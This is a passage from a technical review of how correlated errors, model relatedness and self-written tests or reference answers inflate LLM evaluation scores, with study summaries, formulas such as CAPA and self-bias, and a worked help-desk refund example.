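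Fortuna and Bertalanič also varied the prompts within teams of five different models, giving each model its own method, such as starting from a known quantity or setting an upper and a lower bound. This reduced the team's error by 4.6% compared with the same models under a common prompt, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompt changes they tested.

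Worked examples in a prompt can also push answers in the same direction. In two of Ali's experiments, every question in a run followed the same five solved examples, and the examples changed from run to run. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in the examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but on questions it got right only some of the time, runs that shared an example agreed more often than runs that didn't. There was only one such experiment per model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is still a good reason not to use the same examples in the reference prompt and the tested prompt.

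Two other findings are less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues in which a single model's outputs remained similar despite changes to the prompt or temperature. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 scored academic papers, and prompts with the same meaning produced noticeably different correlations with the authors' own scores. Wording can therefore affect accuracy, but the study doesn't show whether two prompts lead to the same mistakes.

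A new prompt is weak grounds for calling references independent until someone properly measures its effect. If the model learned a 30-day refund period in training, or reads it in an old manual, telling it to be careful gives it no new information.

### Models related by training

Two models with different names can still be related. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of relatedness: the two are the same model, one inherits from the other, or they belong to the same family. A model inherits from another if developers made it by training the other model further or by training a new model on the other's outputs. Models in the same family, such as the versions of GPT, usually have similar designs and overlapping training data.

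The study measured how much a grader favours models trained on text from a model related to the grader. The researchers took 30,000 prompts, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer them, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. Graders then compared the trained copies in pairs.

The *preference leakage score* is the relative amount by which a student's win rate under its related grader exceeds its average under the two graders, averaged over both students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related grader and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its share of the score is 10/50, or 20%. For students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini outputs, the results followed the degree of relatedness:

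| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the grader's outputs | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, and the graders' preference survived both rounds of training. But when the researchers paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the preference scores were close to zero.

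This is evidence about graders. The experiment didn't test how often a student repeats its teacher's wrong answers, though it's reasonable to expect a student to learn some of its teacher's false beliefs. Much of what the students passed on seems to have been style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions, which have a definite answer, showed the least leakage. Li and colleagues point out that most developers don't disclose their training data, so in practice a team often can't tell whether one model learned from another.

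There is direct evidence that models from the same family are more likely to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and another 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On the smaller one, the same-company difference was only 2.2 points.

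Two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other with vision added, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The closest match the researchers single out, at 99.87%, was between a Google model and one from the company Writer. The researchers knew of no public connection between those two models.

The Fermi study found no clear family effect. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.833 when the models came from the same family and 0.825 when they didn't. Manrique and colleagues grouped their 15 models by how often they chose the same option on questions about Colombian law, and the groups reflected ability rather than company. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same option as Gemini 3.1 Pro more often than it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because Opus and Gemini were usually right, with accuracies of 86.9% and 90.5%.

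Taken together, these results make the same family a warning sign, but a different family is not much of an assurance.

### Models from different developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong on a question from the smaller leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would match 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices, which match less often there because most questions had ten options. Some pairs came from the same company, but company effects are too small to explain why the models matched more often than chance.

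More accurate models also had more errors in common. On the smaller leaderboard, when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on errors was about 5.5 points higher, which is over twice the effect of both models coming from the same company. A team that uses the strongest available model to write its references may therefore get fewer errors in them, but a larger share of those errors may match the system's own.

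Newer models share mistakes as well. Manrique and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law. They report that, on average, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They don't explain how they averaged this figure, so it can't be compared with the 60% from the leaderboard. If it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model fails counts as 100%, and two failing models that chose randomly among the wrong options would average 67%.

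Some of these shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key. One question in the Colombian test had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In the Fermi study, the researchers flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key. They could check four of the answers independently, and the models were right each time. Removing all 29 questions made little difference to the results, so mistakes in the key explain only a small part of the overlap in that study.

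On multiple-choice tests, two models that default to the same answer letter will make matching errors even if they share no false belief. Ali tested 24 models and found that, apart from general ability, a preference for certain letters produced the strongest pattern in which questions they got right. Much of that pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Reordering the options shows whether an error stays with the content or with the letter.

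Free-text answers have no answer letters, and the overlap between developers may be smaller there. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is encouraging for a team that wants to use another developer's model for its references, but the figure leaves out errors that Llama made only some of the time, and a single reference could still contain one of those.

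For numerical answers, correlated errors can overstate how much models from different developers have in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three act like a single source with some noise. But the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no information in common.

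The Fermi study has a similar problem, because every model tends to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even with that trend removed, the models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The models therefore share more than a habit of guessing towards the middle, though the study doesn't establish whether the remaining overlap comes from similar training text or from the questions themselves.

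### Measuring the overlap

A team that has correct answers to some questions can calculate the overlap for its own pair of models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

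Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. If p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that the first and second models choose option y, observed agreement is the average of Σ p₁(y)p₂(y). For a model compared with itself, this is the self-agreement Σ p(y)² from the previous section.

Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Write a₁ and a₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and k for the number of options. Then

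expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

(If k varies, 1/(k − 1) is averaged over the questions.) This is the match formula with c set to zero and m set to its chance level. A CAPA of 0 therefore means the models agree as often as independent models would. A positive value means they agree more often, and a negative value means they agree less often. The maximum is 1. If a model's probabilities are not available, the team can assign a probability of 1 to the option the model chose and 0 to the others.

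Suppose the help-desk questions had four options. The assistant's accuracy is 0.695, so its expected agreement with a second run, if their errors were independent, is 0.483 + 0.093/3 = 0.514. Observed agreement is 0.880, so CAPA is (0.880 − 0.514)/(1 − 0.514) = 0.75. A replacement with independent errors would score about 0, and a stored copy would score 1.

CAPA improves on an older measure, *error consistency*, which also adjusts for accuracy but is based only on whether two models are right or wrong on the same questions. Two models that are always wrong but never give the same answer have perfect error consistency. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, which agrees with the leaderboard results.

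Tieman and Markou object that CAPA includes agreement on right answers. This matters here because CAPA can be positive even when two models never give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and fail on the same 30%, but always choose different wrong options. They agree on 70% of the questions, expected agreement is 0.52, and CAPA is 0.18/0.48 = 0.375. If one model's answers served as references for the other, there would be no shared wrong answers and the score would equal the true accuracy of 70%. A team should therefore also count the questions on which both sides give the same wrong answer.

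Tieman and Markou use a measure that concentrates on failures. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it takes the share in which both are wrong in the same way, and then corrects for chance. They wanted to know whether one can predict this figure from ordinary text, without any benchmark answers. They had 38 models respond 50 times each to 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the responses by how well they compress together:

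distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

C(x) is the length of text x after compression, and xy is x followed by text y. If y repeats patterns from x, the joined text compresses well and the distance is small. The researchers then subtracted the part of the distance that scrambled versions of the texts could explain, leaving differences in how the models order their text.

Across ten benchmarks, pairs of models with a larger corrected distance had fewer matching failures. The rank correlation between distance and matching failures, adjusted for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten. Average correlated failure was 0.167 in the closest fifth of pairs and 0.086 in the most distant fifth. It barely changed when pairs were grouped by difference in meaning, so two models whose answers read differently are not necessarily independent.

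The effect is consistent but modest. The correction is essential because the uncorrected distance was mildly associated with more shared failure. A team could use the method to choose which models to examine first, but not to certify a particular pair.

### Questions that a model wrote

The final row of the table concerns the questions, and an experiment by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) shows why it belongs there. In *Shared Imagination*, they asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, on 17 college topics from physics to religion. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a question about which celestial event announces the return of a sage in the sacred texts of an invented faith.

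Each model wrote questions in two ways. For a *direct question*, it invented a concept, four options and a "correct" answer all at once. For a *context question*, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about an invented concept, then a question the paragraph could answer. Each of the 13 models wrote 20 questions of each kind per topic, for a total of 8,840.

Every model then answered its own questions and every other model's in a new session, with the options shuffled and without seeing the paragraph. There was no fact to know, and random guessing would match the invented key 25% of the time. The models matched it on 54% of the direct questions they answered and 86% of the context questions, and the best pair reached 96%.

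On direct questions, models usually did best when they or a model from their own family had written the question. On context questions, this advantage mostly disappeared, and a few strong models did slightly better than the rest regardless of which model wrote the question. Some models often refused to answer direct questions but almost never refused context questions.

The options contained clues to the correct answers. In context questions, the correct option tended to be the longest, and for most of the question-writing models it was the longest more than half the time. Always choosing the longest option would beat chance but fall well short of 86%. Three AI researchers tried to answer 340 of the questions by reasoning about the options and did much worse than the models. Choosing the option that a model could best predict as a continuation of the question did no better than the researchers.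 The original order of the options also contained clues, since restoring it helped models most on their own direct questions.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared habits come from the training text. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX scored at or barely above chance, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well even before they were trained to follow instructions. Since many developers don't publish their training data, the researchers couldn't test this explanation.

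An evaluation built from these questions would have reported an accuracy of 54% or 86% in a subject with no facts. Using another company's model to write the key would not have prevented this. The result is most relevant to a team that has a model write a multiple-choice test from its manuals. Such a team could give the questions to a model without the manuals and count how many of its answers still match the key. The result doesn't apply directly to the help-desk test, where customers wrote the questions and the answers are free text, with no options to give clues.

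## How much scores rise when a model writes its own test

In the help-desk example, which used invented numbers, the assistant's score of 88% was about 18 points above its accuracy. Researchers have mostly measured smaller effects in real models. The size of the effect depends on who wrote the reference answers, who checked them and what the evaluation compares.

### Seven models taking one another's tests

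*Silencer* reports the most detailed measurements. Seven models each wrote one test in mathematics and one in language understanding, with reference answers, and then each model took all the tests. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each test had 50 questions per subtopic, such as algebra. For comparison, the models also took MATH and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks with human reference answers.

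Raw scores would be misleading because some models write easier tests than others. *Silencer* therefore divides each score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. In this experiment, the reference models were the same seven.

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human benchmark

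Suppose a model scores 63% on the human benchmark and 69% on its own test, and the seven models average 60% on both. Its relative scores are 1.05 and 1.15, so its self-bias is 0.10. Because self-bias is measured relative to the average score, 0.10 equals 6 percentage points when the average is 60% but 3 points when it is 30%.

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score were 60%, that would be about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. A larger set of runs added commonsense reasoning, a simpler way of generating tests and nine more reference models. Across these runs, average self-bias ranged from 0.080 to 0.143 for the six combinations of subject and method, before any attempt to reduce it. Models' scores on the generated tests correlated only moderately with their scores on the human benchmarks (0.58 to 0.79).

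This measure shows how far a model moves ahead of the others on its own test, which is not the same as how far its score exceeds its accuracy. A wrong reference can earn its writer a point and cost a correct rival one, and both effects raise the writer's relative score. (The writer's own score also counts towards the average, which makes the measured self-bias slightly smaller than it would be against the other six models alone.)

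### Wrong answers, topics and wording

*Silencer* changed one part of the test at a time to find out where the advantage comes from. To measure the effect of wrong reference answers, it kept the human benchmark's questions but used each model's own answers as the references. To measure the effect of question choice, it had each model write the questions, then had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them. To measure the effect of wording, it had each model paraphrase the human questions and kept the human answers.

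| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

*Silencer* attributes 67% of the total effect to wrong reference answers in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That total is the sum of three parts, and it exceeds the measured self-bias by a third in mathematics and by nearly a fifth in language understanding. The parts evidently overlap, so the percentages are rough. The sum may also be too large because models tend to write questions they can answer. Their reference answers would then be wrong less often on their own questions than on the human questions *Silencer* used to estimate the effect of wrong answers.

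The researchers used o3-mini in place of human annotators because hiring people for every setting was impractical. This substitution is doubtful for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, since OpenAI made all three models. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the other two, part of the effect listed in the table under the choice of questions comes from those shared mistakes. The figure for wrong reference answers doesn't have this problem, because it is based on the human benchmark's own answers.

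That figure also comes closest to the help-desk team's situation, in which customers wrote the questions and the model wrote the references. By the same measure, with the assistant and the vendor's replacement as the two reference models, the help-desk assistant's self-bias would be 0.28, three times the figure for mathematics. The invented assistant is an extreme case because about 30% of its references are wrong. In the mathematics tests that the seven models had written, o3-mini marked 12% of the reference answers wrong on average, ranging from 7% for QwQ-32B to 18% for Qwen-Plus. Shared errors can't outnumber wrong references, so on those tests they could add at most about 12 points to a typical score. A team with less accurate references could see a larger distortion than *Silencer* found.

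The effect of wording is small, but there is other evidence for it. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, had four models rephrase benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Every model then rated, from 1 to 10, how confident it was that the original answer still held. As the share of rephrased questions grew, cases where only the rephrasing model was confident became more common, while cases where only that model had doubts stayed about as common as before.

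Chen and colleagues conclude that models rephrase questions in ways that suit their own strengths. A simpler explanation is that some rephrasings changed the meaning and the model that wrote them did not detect the change. In either case, the model would have an advantage on its own version of the test.

### Negative values and contamination

Some models in *Silencer* did relatively worse on most of the generated tests than on the human benchmark, so their measured bias was negative. *Silencer* attributes this to training-data contamination. A model that saw the MATH questions during training has an inflated relative score on MATH, and subtracting that score makes its results on every other test look poor. The uncontaminated models then look better than they should on generated tests, including tests they didn't write.

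To check this, the researchers used ConStat, which predicts a model's score on the human benchmark from its scores on synthetic tests and flags a model that does better than predicted. In mathematics it flagged QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. In language understanding it flagged those two along with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These were the models with negative values, which fits the explanation. But both models flagged in mathematics are reasoning models, and if the human benchmark contains harder problems than the generated tests, a strong reasoning model might also do better than predicted without having seen any of the benchmark's problems.

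Contamination makes the figure for any single model hard to interpret, but it has no effect on the average over the seven. The reference models are the same seven models, so their relative scores on any one test must average exactly 1, whatever they saw in training. The human benchmark therefore drops out:

average self-bias = average relative score on own tests − 1

The 0.103 for mathematics means that a model's score on its own test was, on average, 10.3% above the seven-model average for that test.

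### Translation tests without an answer key

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written a text graded all three translations of it, seeing the original but no reference translation. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages in which these models still make many mistakes. Because the grading used no reference answers, wrong ones can't explain the results, though they were the largest part of the self-bias in *Silencer*. The remaining explanations are the choice of texts and the grader's self-preference.

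The study ranks the three translations of each text, with 1 for the best. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative value means that the model ranks better on its own. These figures are measured in places in a ranking of three and can't be converted into *Silencer*'s.

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on both of the others, with average ranks of 1.56 and 1.78, and first on its own with 1.12. (All the averages are fairly close to 1, apparently because many translations tied and shared the better rank.)

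The study also tested writing and grading separately. In one experiment the models only wrote the texts, and MetricX, a translation metric that needs no reference, scored the results. In another the models only graded, using texts that people had written.

| Self-bias, translation into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts, MetricX scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
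| People write the texts, model grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* concludes that the two biases compound, but only Claude's figures look like two biases adding up. All three models were more biased when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were most biased when they only graded, so for those two the grader alone may account for most of the bias. The comparison is inexact because the texts differ between the rows.

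#### Texts that suit their writer

Researchers who generate a translation test often ask a model for the source text and a reference translation together. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* used MetricX scores, where lower is better, to test whether this changes which texts a model writes. For Bemba, Gemini's score improved from 8.49 to 2.73 when it wrote a reference along with the text. GPT-4.1's improved from 5.33 to 4.76 and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89. Scores also improved for Aymara. The models apparently avoided texts that they couldn't translate well. A model that writes help-desk questions and answers together might also avoid difficult questions.

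Part of Gemini's large improvement may come from how it translates its own repetitive texts. When it wrote source texts alone, 22% of them repeated the same words over and over. In one Aymara text, it repeated a single word dozens of times, then translated the whole string as "various other activities". The other models were somewhat more likely to keep Gemini's repetition when translating into English. For the repetitive Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of its translations, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude.

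Self-bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts. Each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. Using MetricX as the scorer, the researchers compared the 50 most varied texts from each model with the 50 least varied. Self-bias was weaker on the varied texts for all three models, shrinking from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.21 to about zero for Claude. This supports the idea that a model does better on text that contains its own writing habits.

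#### How far the translation results carry over

These figures are probably too high for an ordinary test in English. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was at most 0.15 places in either direction. In translation from Chinese to English, all three models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for bias.

The models also wrote and graded chatbot prompts, and the study reports near-zero self-bias on this task in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba. A team that works in English may therefore still have this problem.

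With only three models, the study has to treat two models' assessments of the third as correct. If both underrate a good translator, its accurate assessment of itself will look like bias. The researchers also had the three models rank three weaker open models on Bemba, and all three gave the same order. They take this as a sign that strong models can reliably benchmark weaker ones. This is useful evidence about grading other systems, but it doesn't test self-bias, because none of the models that wrote the tests was among those ranked.

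### Rankings of document-based assistants

A team choosing between versions of its assistant may care only about how they rank. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether RAG systems rank in the same order on generated questions as on human ones. They used four document collections, two based on Wikipedia and two from Pega's product and sales documentation. For each collection they had about 100 questions with human reference answers and 100 that GPT-4o wrote and answered from sampled documents.

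They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in all four systems, and only the retrieval settings varied. The systems fetched up to 1, 5 or 10 passages, and one of them dropped the requirement that a passage be sufficiently similar to the question. The average τ over the four collections was 0.84 for BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with the reference, and 0.67 for ROUGE and for embedding similarity. The synthetic tests thus produced few ordering mistakes, but four systems make only six pairs, so a single swap lowers τ from 1 to 0.67.

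The second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. Agreement was now low for many combinations of collection and scorer. For some, τ was negative, meaning the synthetic test put more pairs of models in the opposite order than in the same order.

#### Why a shared bias can cancel

Retrieval settings are easier to compare than answering models because a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking. Suppose two retrieval settings should score 60 and 66, but both use GPT-4o mini, whose style resembles the GPT-4o references closely enough to add 8 points. They score 68 and 74, so the better setting still ranks first. Now suppose two answering models should score 66 and 70, and only the first writes like GPT-4o. With the same 8 points added, it scores 74 and ranks above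 the better model.

The cancellation isn't complete, because generated questions can also give misleading retrieval scores. GPT-4o wrote each question from one document, so the top search result usually contained enough to answer it. Real users' questions more often need several passages. The difference affects context precision, a grader's judgment of whether the useful passages rank near the top of the search results. Every retrieval setting scored well on the synthetic tests, but the single-passage setting scored clearly worse on most of the human tests. The average τ for context precision was only 0.08. A help-desk team that tuned its search on generated questions might therefore conclude that one passage is enough.

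#### Rival explanations

Van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor agreement in the second experiment. The synthetic test may favour GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote it, or the two tests may pose different tasks. GPT-4o's questions were mostly narrower and more technical than those of real users. Human answers averaged 4 words in one Wikipedia collection and 204 in the sales collection, while GPT-4o's answers were of similar length in every collection. The models answering the questions differ in style, so a change in the kind of question could affect them unequally even if the test did not favour GPT-4o's style.

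Some evidence supports the second explanation. The rankings also disagreed under two measures that don't use reference answers, so a biased answer key can't be the whole cause. The study doesn't separate the two explanations any further. A second synthetic test written by another developer's model would have helped, because a preference for GPT-4o's style should have weakened while the difference in tasks remained.

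The study reports no significance tests because it ranked so few systems. Its human benchmark is also imperfect, because experts made the references for the two Pega collections by editing a deployed assistant's answers.

The systems scored consistently higher on the synthetic tests than on the human ones. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library cataloguing tasks, cites a similar result by Gill and colleagues, who had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human originals. A high score on a generated test can therefore come from easy questions as well as from self-bias. Easy questions raise every system's score, so *Silencer* removes most of their effect by dividing by the average score.

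### Later tests for self-bias

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated *Silencer*'s main measurement on current models, using each model's own answers to human-written questions as the answer key. Several new benchmarks test whether models score higher on questions they wrote, and most show little or no advantage. These benchmarks differ from the help-desk test in ways that make shared errors less likely.

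*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) uses models from the same period as *Silencer*'s. Four of them wrote puzzles, such as a paragraph in which one sentence doesn't belong, and all four took all the tests:

| Writer of the test | Writer's score | Average score of the four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 63.1% |
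| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4% | 52.4% |

Average self-bias is −0.008 by the formula above, effectively zero. The way the models wrote these tests may explain the difference from *Silencer*. A model that plants an out-of-place sentence in a paragraph knows where it is without solving the puzzle, so its weaknesses as a solver are less likely to end up in the answer key. A separate step also rejected unclear puzzles, and whenever another agent solved a puzzle, the writer had to produce a harder version.

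*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,800 code-completion tasks written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. After allowing for the difficulty of each writer's tasks, the estimated effect of sharing a developer with the task's writer on a model's chance of passing was small and not statistically significant. Model rankings on the three writers' tasks agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.91.

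This is good news for a team with similar safeguards. Hidden tests ran the code to check whether it worked, so a wrong answer couldn't earn a point just by matching the reference. Automatic checks and human reviewers had removed about one in eight of the original tasks. The models that wrote the tasks were older than the models being tested, so no model was tested on its own questions. The help-desk team's "expected answer" column has none of these safeguards.

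*RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 graders by how well they judge pairs of conversations generated by a model. The researchers built the test once with GPT-5.5 and again with Claude Opus 4.7. Each of these two models did better on the version it had written, while the other graders' ranks barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither version, came first on both. A team can learn a good deal about the other models from such a test if it disregards the writer's own result.

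The average advantage can be near zero even when individual models gain or lose a lot. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) had agents from several model families carry out tasks with live software tools and recorded the effects of the successful runs. A tested agent passes if it reproduces the required effects, whatever it says in its final answer. The researchers compared each model's score on tasks from its own family with its score on the rest. Across 17 models, the own-family advantage averaged only 0.5 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher on its own family's tasks and GLM-5.1 26 points higher, while MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored about 19 points lower.

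Self-bias doesn't explain all of this. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a family that writes easy tasks will appear to favour itself even if every other model scores just as well on them. Judging by the published scores, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested on only about 25 to 30 tasks from their own families, too few for a precise estimate. GLM-5.1 was tested on about 115, so chance is a less likely explanation for its advantage. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1's overall score dropped from 50.3% to 46.4% and it fell from second place to third. The rest of the ranking hardly changed.

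## Obtaining references from an independent source

*Silencer* traced most of a model's advantage on its own tests to wrong reference answers, so the best remedy is to take the answers from a source that doesn't make the assistant's mistakes. The options below start with the sources least likely to repeat those mistakes. For each question, a team can use the first option that works.

The example throughout is the same help-desk question, "How long do I have to ask for a refund?" The company's terms allow 14 days from purchase. The assistant answers 30 days, a figure that also appears on an old page of the manual.

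### Answers from a computation or a record

The team can get some reference answers without having a person or a model write them. The billing system has to apply the refund period, so the team can look up the setting with a database query. They can also submit test requests 14 and 15 days after a purchase and see which ones the system accepts. Neither result depends on a model's training or on the old manual.

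Shared errors can return if a model helps to build the computation. If the assistant's model writes the query and picks the wrong field, such as the period for annual plans, the reference may be wrong in the same way as the assistant's answer. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a coding task can repeat the error in both the program and the tests, so someone else should write the tests. If the billing system differs from the published terms, the team has found a problem that matters more than the evaluation. Most of the effort is an engineer's work on the first query, since further questions of the same type take almost no extra work. But many questions, such as how to word a complaint, have no computable answer.

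The team can also start from a known fact and write a question that it answers. For example, the record "refund period, monthly plans: 14 days" answers the question "I bought a monthly plan ten days ago. Can I still get my money back?" Because the answer is fixed before the question is written, even a model can word the question without having to know the answer. The puzzle tests described earlier, which showed no self-bias, also started from fixed answers. If a model instead generates both questions and answers from a manual page, the answers depend on it reading the page correctly.

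The record may still be out of date, or the question may not quite fit it. If the model drops the word "monthly", for example, the reference is wrong for customers with another plan, so a person should check a sample. A model that words the questions may also keep the small advantages that *Silencer* measured from the wording and choice of questions. The method takes little work but covers only facts that the company records. To keep the questions realistic, the team can match each of its 2,000 customer questions to a record that answers it, where one exists.

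### Experts writing from the documents

If an answer takes explanation or judgment, someone who knows the product should write it from the current documents without seeing the assistant's output. For the refund question, the expert opens the terms, finds the 14 days and notes the clause. This removes errors that come from the model but not errors in the documents. The team should therefore give the expert the terms themselves, not just the assistant's document collection, which includes the old manual.

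Independent references are rare even in research. For *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) needed a test of document-based systems whose references were written without a language model, and they found only one public example. It comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. For each of 19 report requests, assessors read the relevant documents in Chinese, Russian or Farsi and wrote 10 to 20 questions with correct answers.

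References written by people can also contain errors, from either the people or the software that processes their work. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected the reference transcripts of a standard speech-recognition test. The correctors could consult four independent human transcripts but no output from any speech recogniser. Most of the changes fixed a fault in the script that converts the transcripts for scoring, so a team should also inspect its references after the last conversion.

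Mistakes in the references distort the score less when they are unrelated to the assistant's mistakes than when the assistant shares them. Suppose 95% of the experts' references are correct and their mistakes never match the assistant's. The assistant, which is 69.5% accurate, then scores 0.95 × 0.695, or 66%. That is 3.5 points too low, whereas grading the assistant against its own references gives a score 18 points too high.

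At five minutes each, 2,000 independent references take about 167 hours to obtain, but a random sample of 300 takes 25. The smaller independent set is usually a better choice than a larger self-generated one, because adding more self-generated references doesn't correct the score.

#### Lists of required facts

Experts don't have to write full answers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that people decide which facts an answer needs and that a model only checks whether each fact is there. Dietz calls these facts *nuggets* and sorts them into "must have", "should have" and "avoid". For the refund question, an answer must have the 14 days and the starting date, should link to the request form, and must avoid the 30 days.

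In Dietz's prototype tool, the expert first reads answers from several systems and highlights important passages or takes notes. A model then turns the expert's notes into a standard question. It may tidy the wording but may not propose facts. The tool shows which answers the question would match, so the expert can make it broader or narrower. Finally, the expert checks whether the resulting ranking of systems makes sense.

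Dietz shows experts the systems' answers because people find it hard to list everything important from memory. This is risky for a factual question, because if every answer gives 30 days, the expert may highlight that figure even if it is wrong. Dietz recommends hiding the systems' names and shuffling the answers, which guards against favouritism but not against an error that all the systems share. The help-desk team could have its expert first list the facts from the terms, then check the systems' answers for anything the list missed.

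The prototype stores each nugget only as an open-ended question, so an answer of 30 days addresses "How many days does a customer have?" as fully as an answer of 14. The team should therefore store the accepted answer with the question, as the TREC assessors did.

Dietz presents a design but doesn't test how much bias it removes. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a short web page with the same proposal, adds that the lists are a safeguard only if no AI generated them. A list takes less writing than a polished answer and works for any number of systems, but the model doing the matching can still make mistakes.

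### Experts correcting a machine's draft

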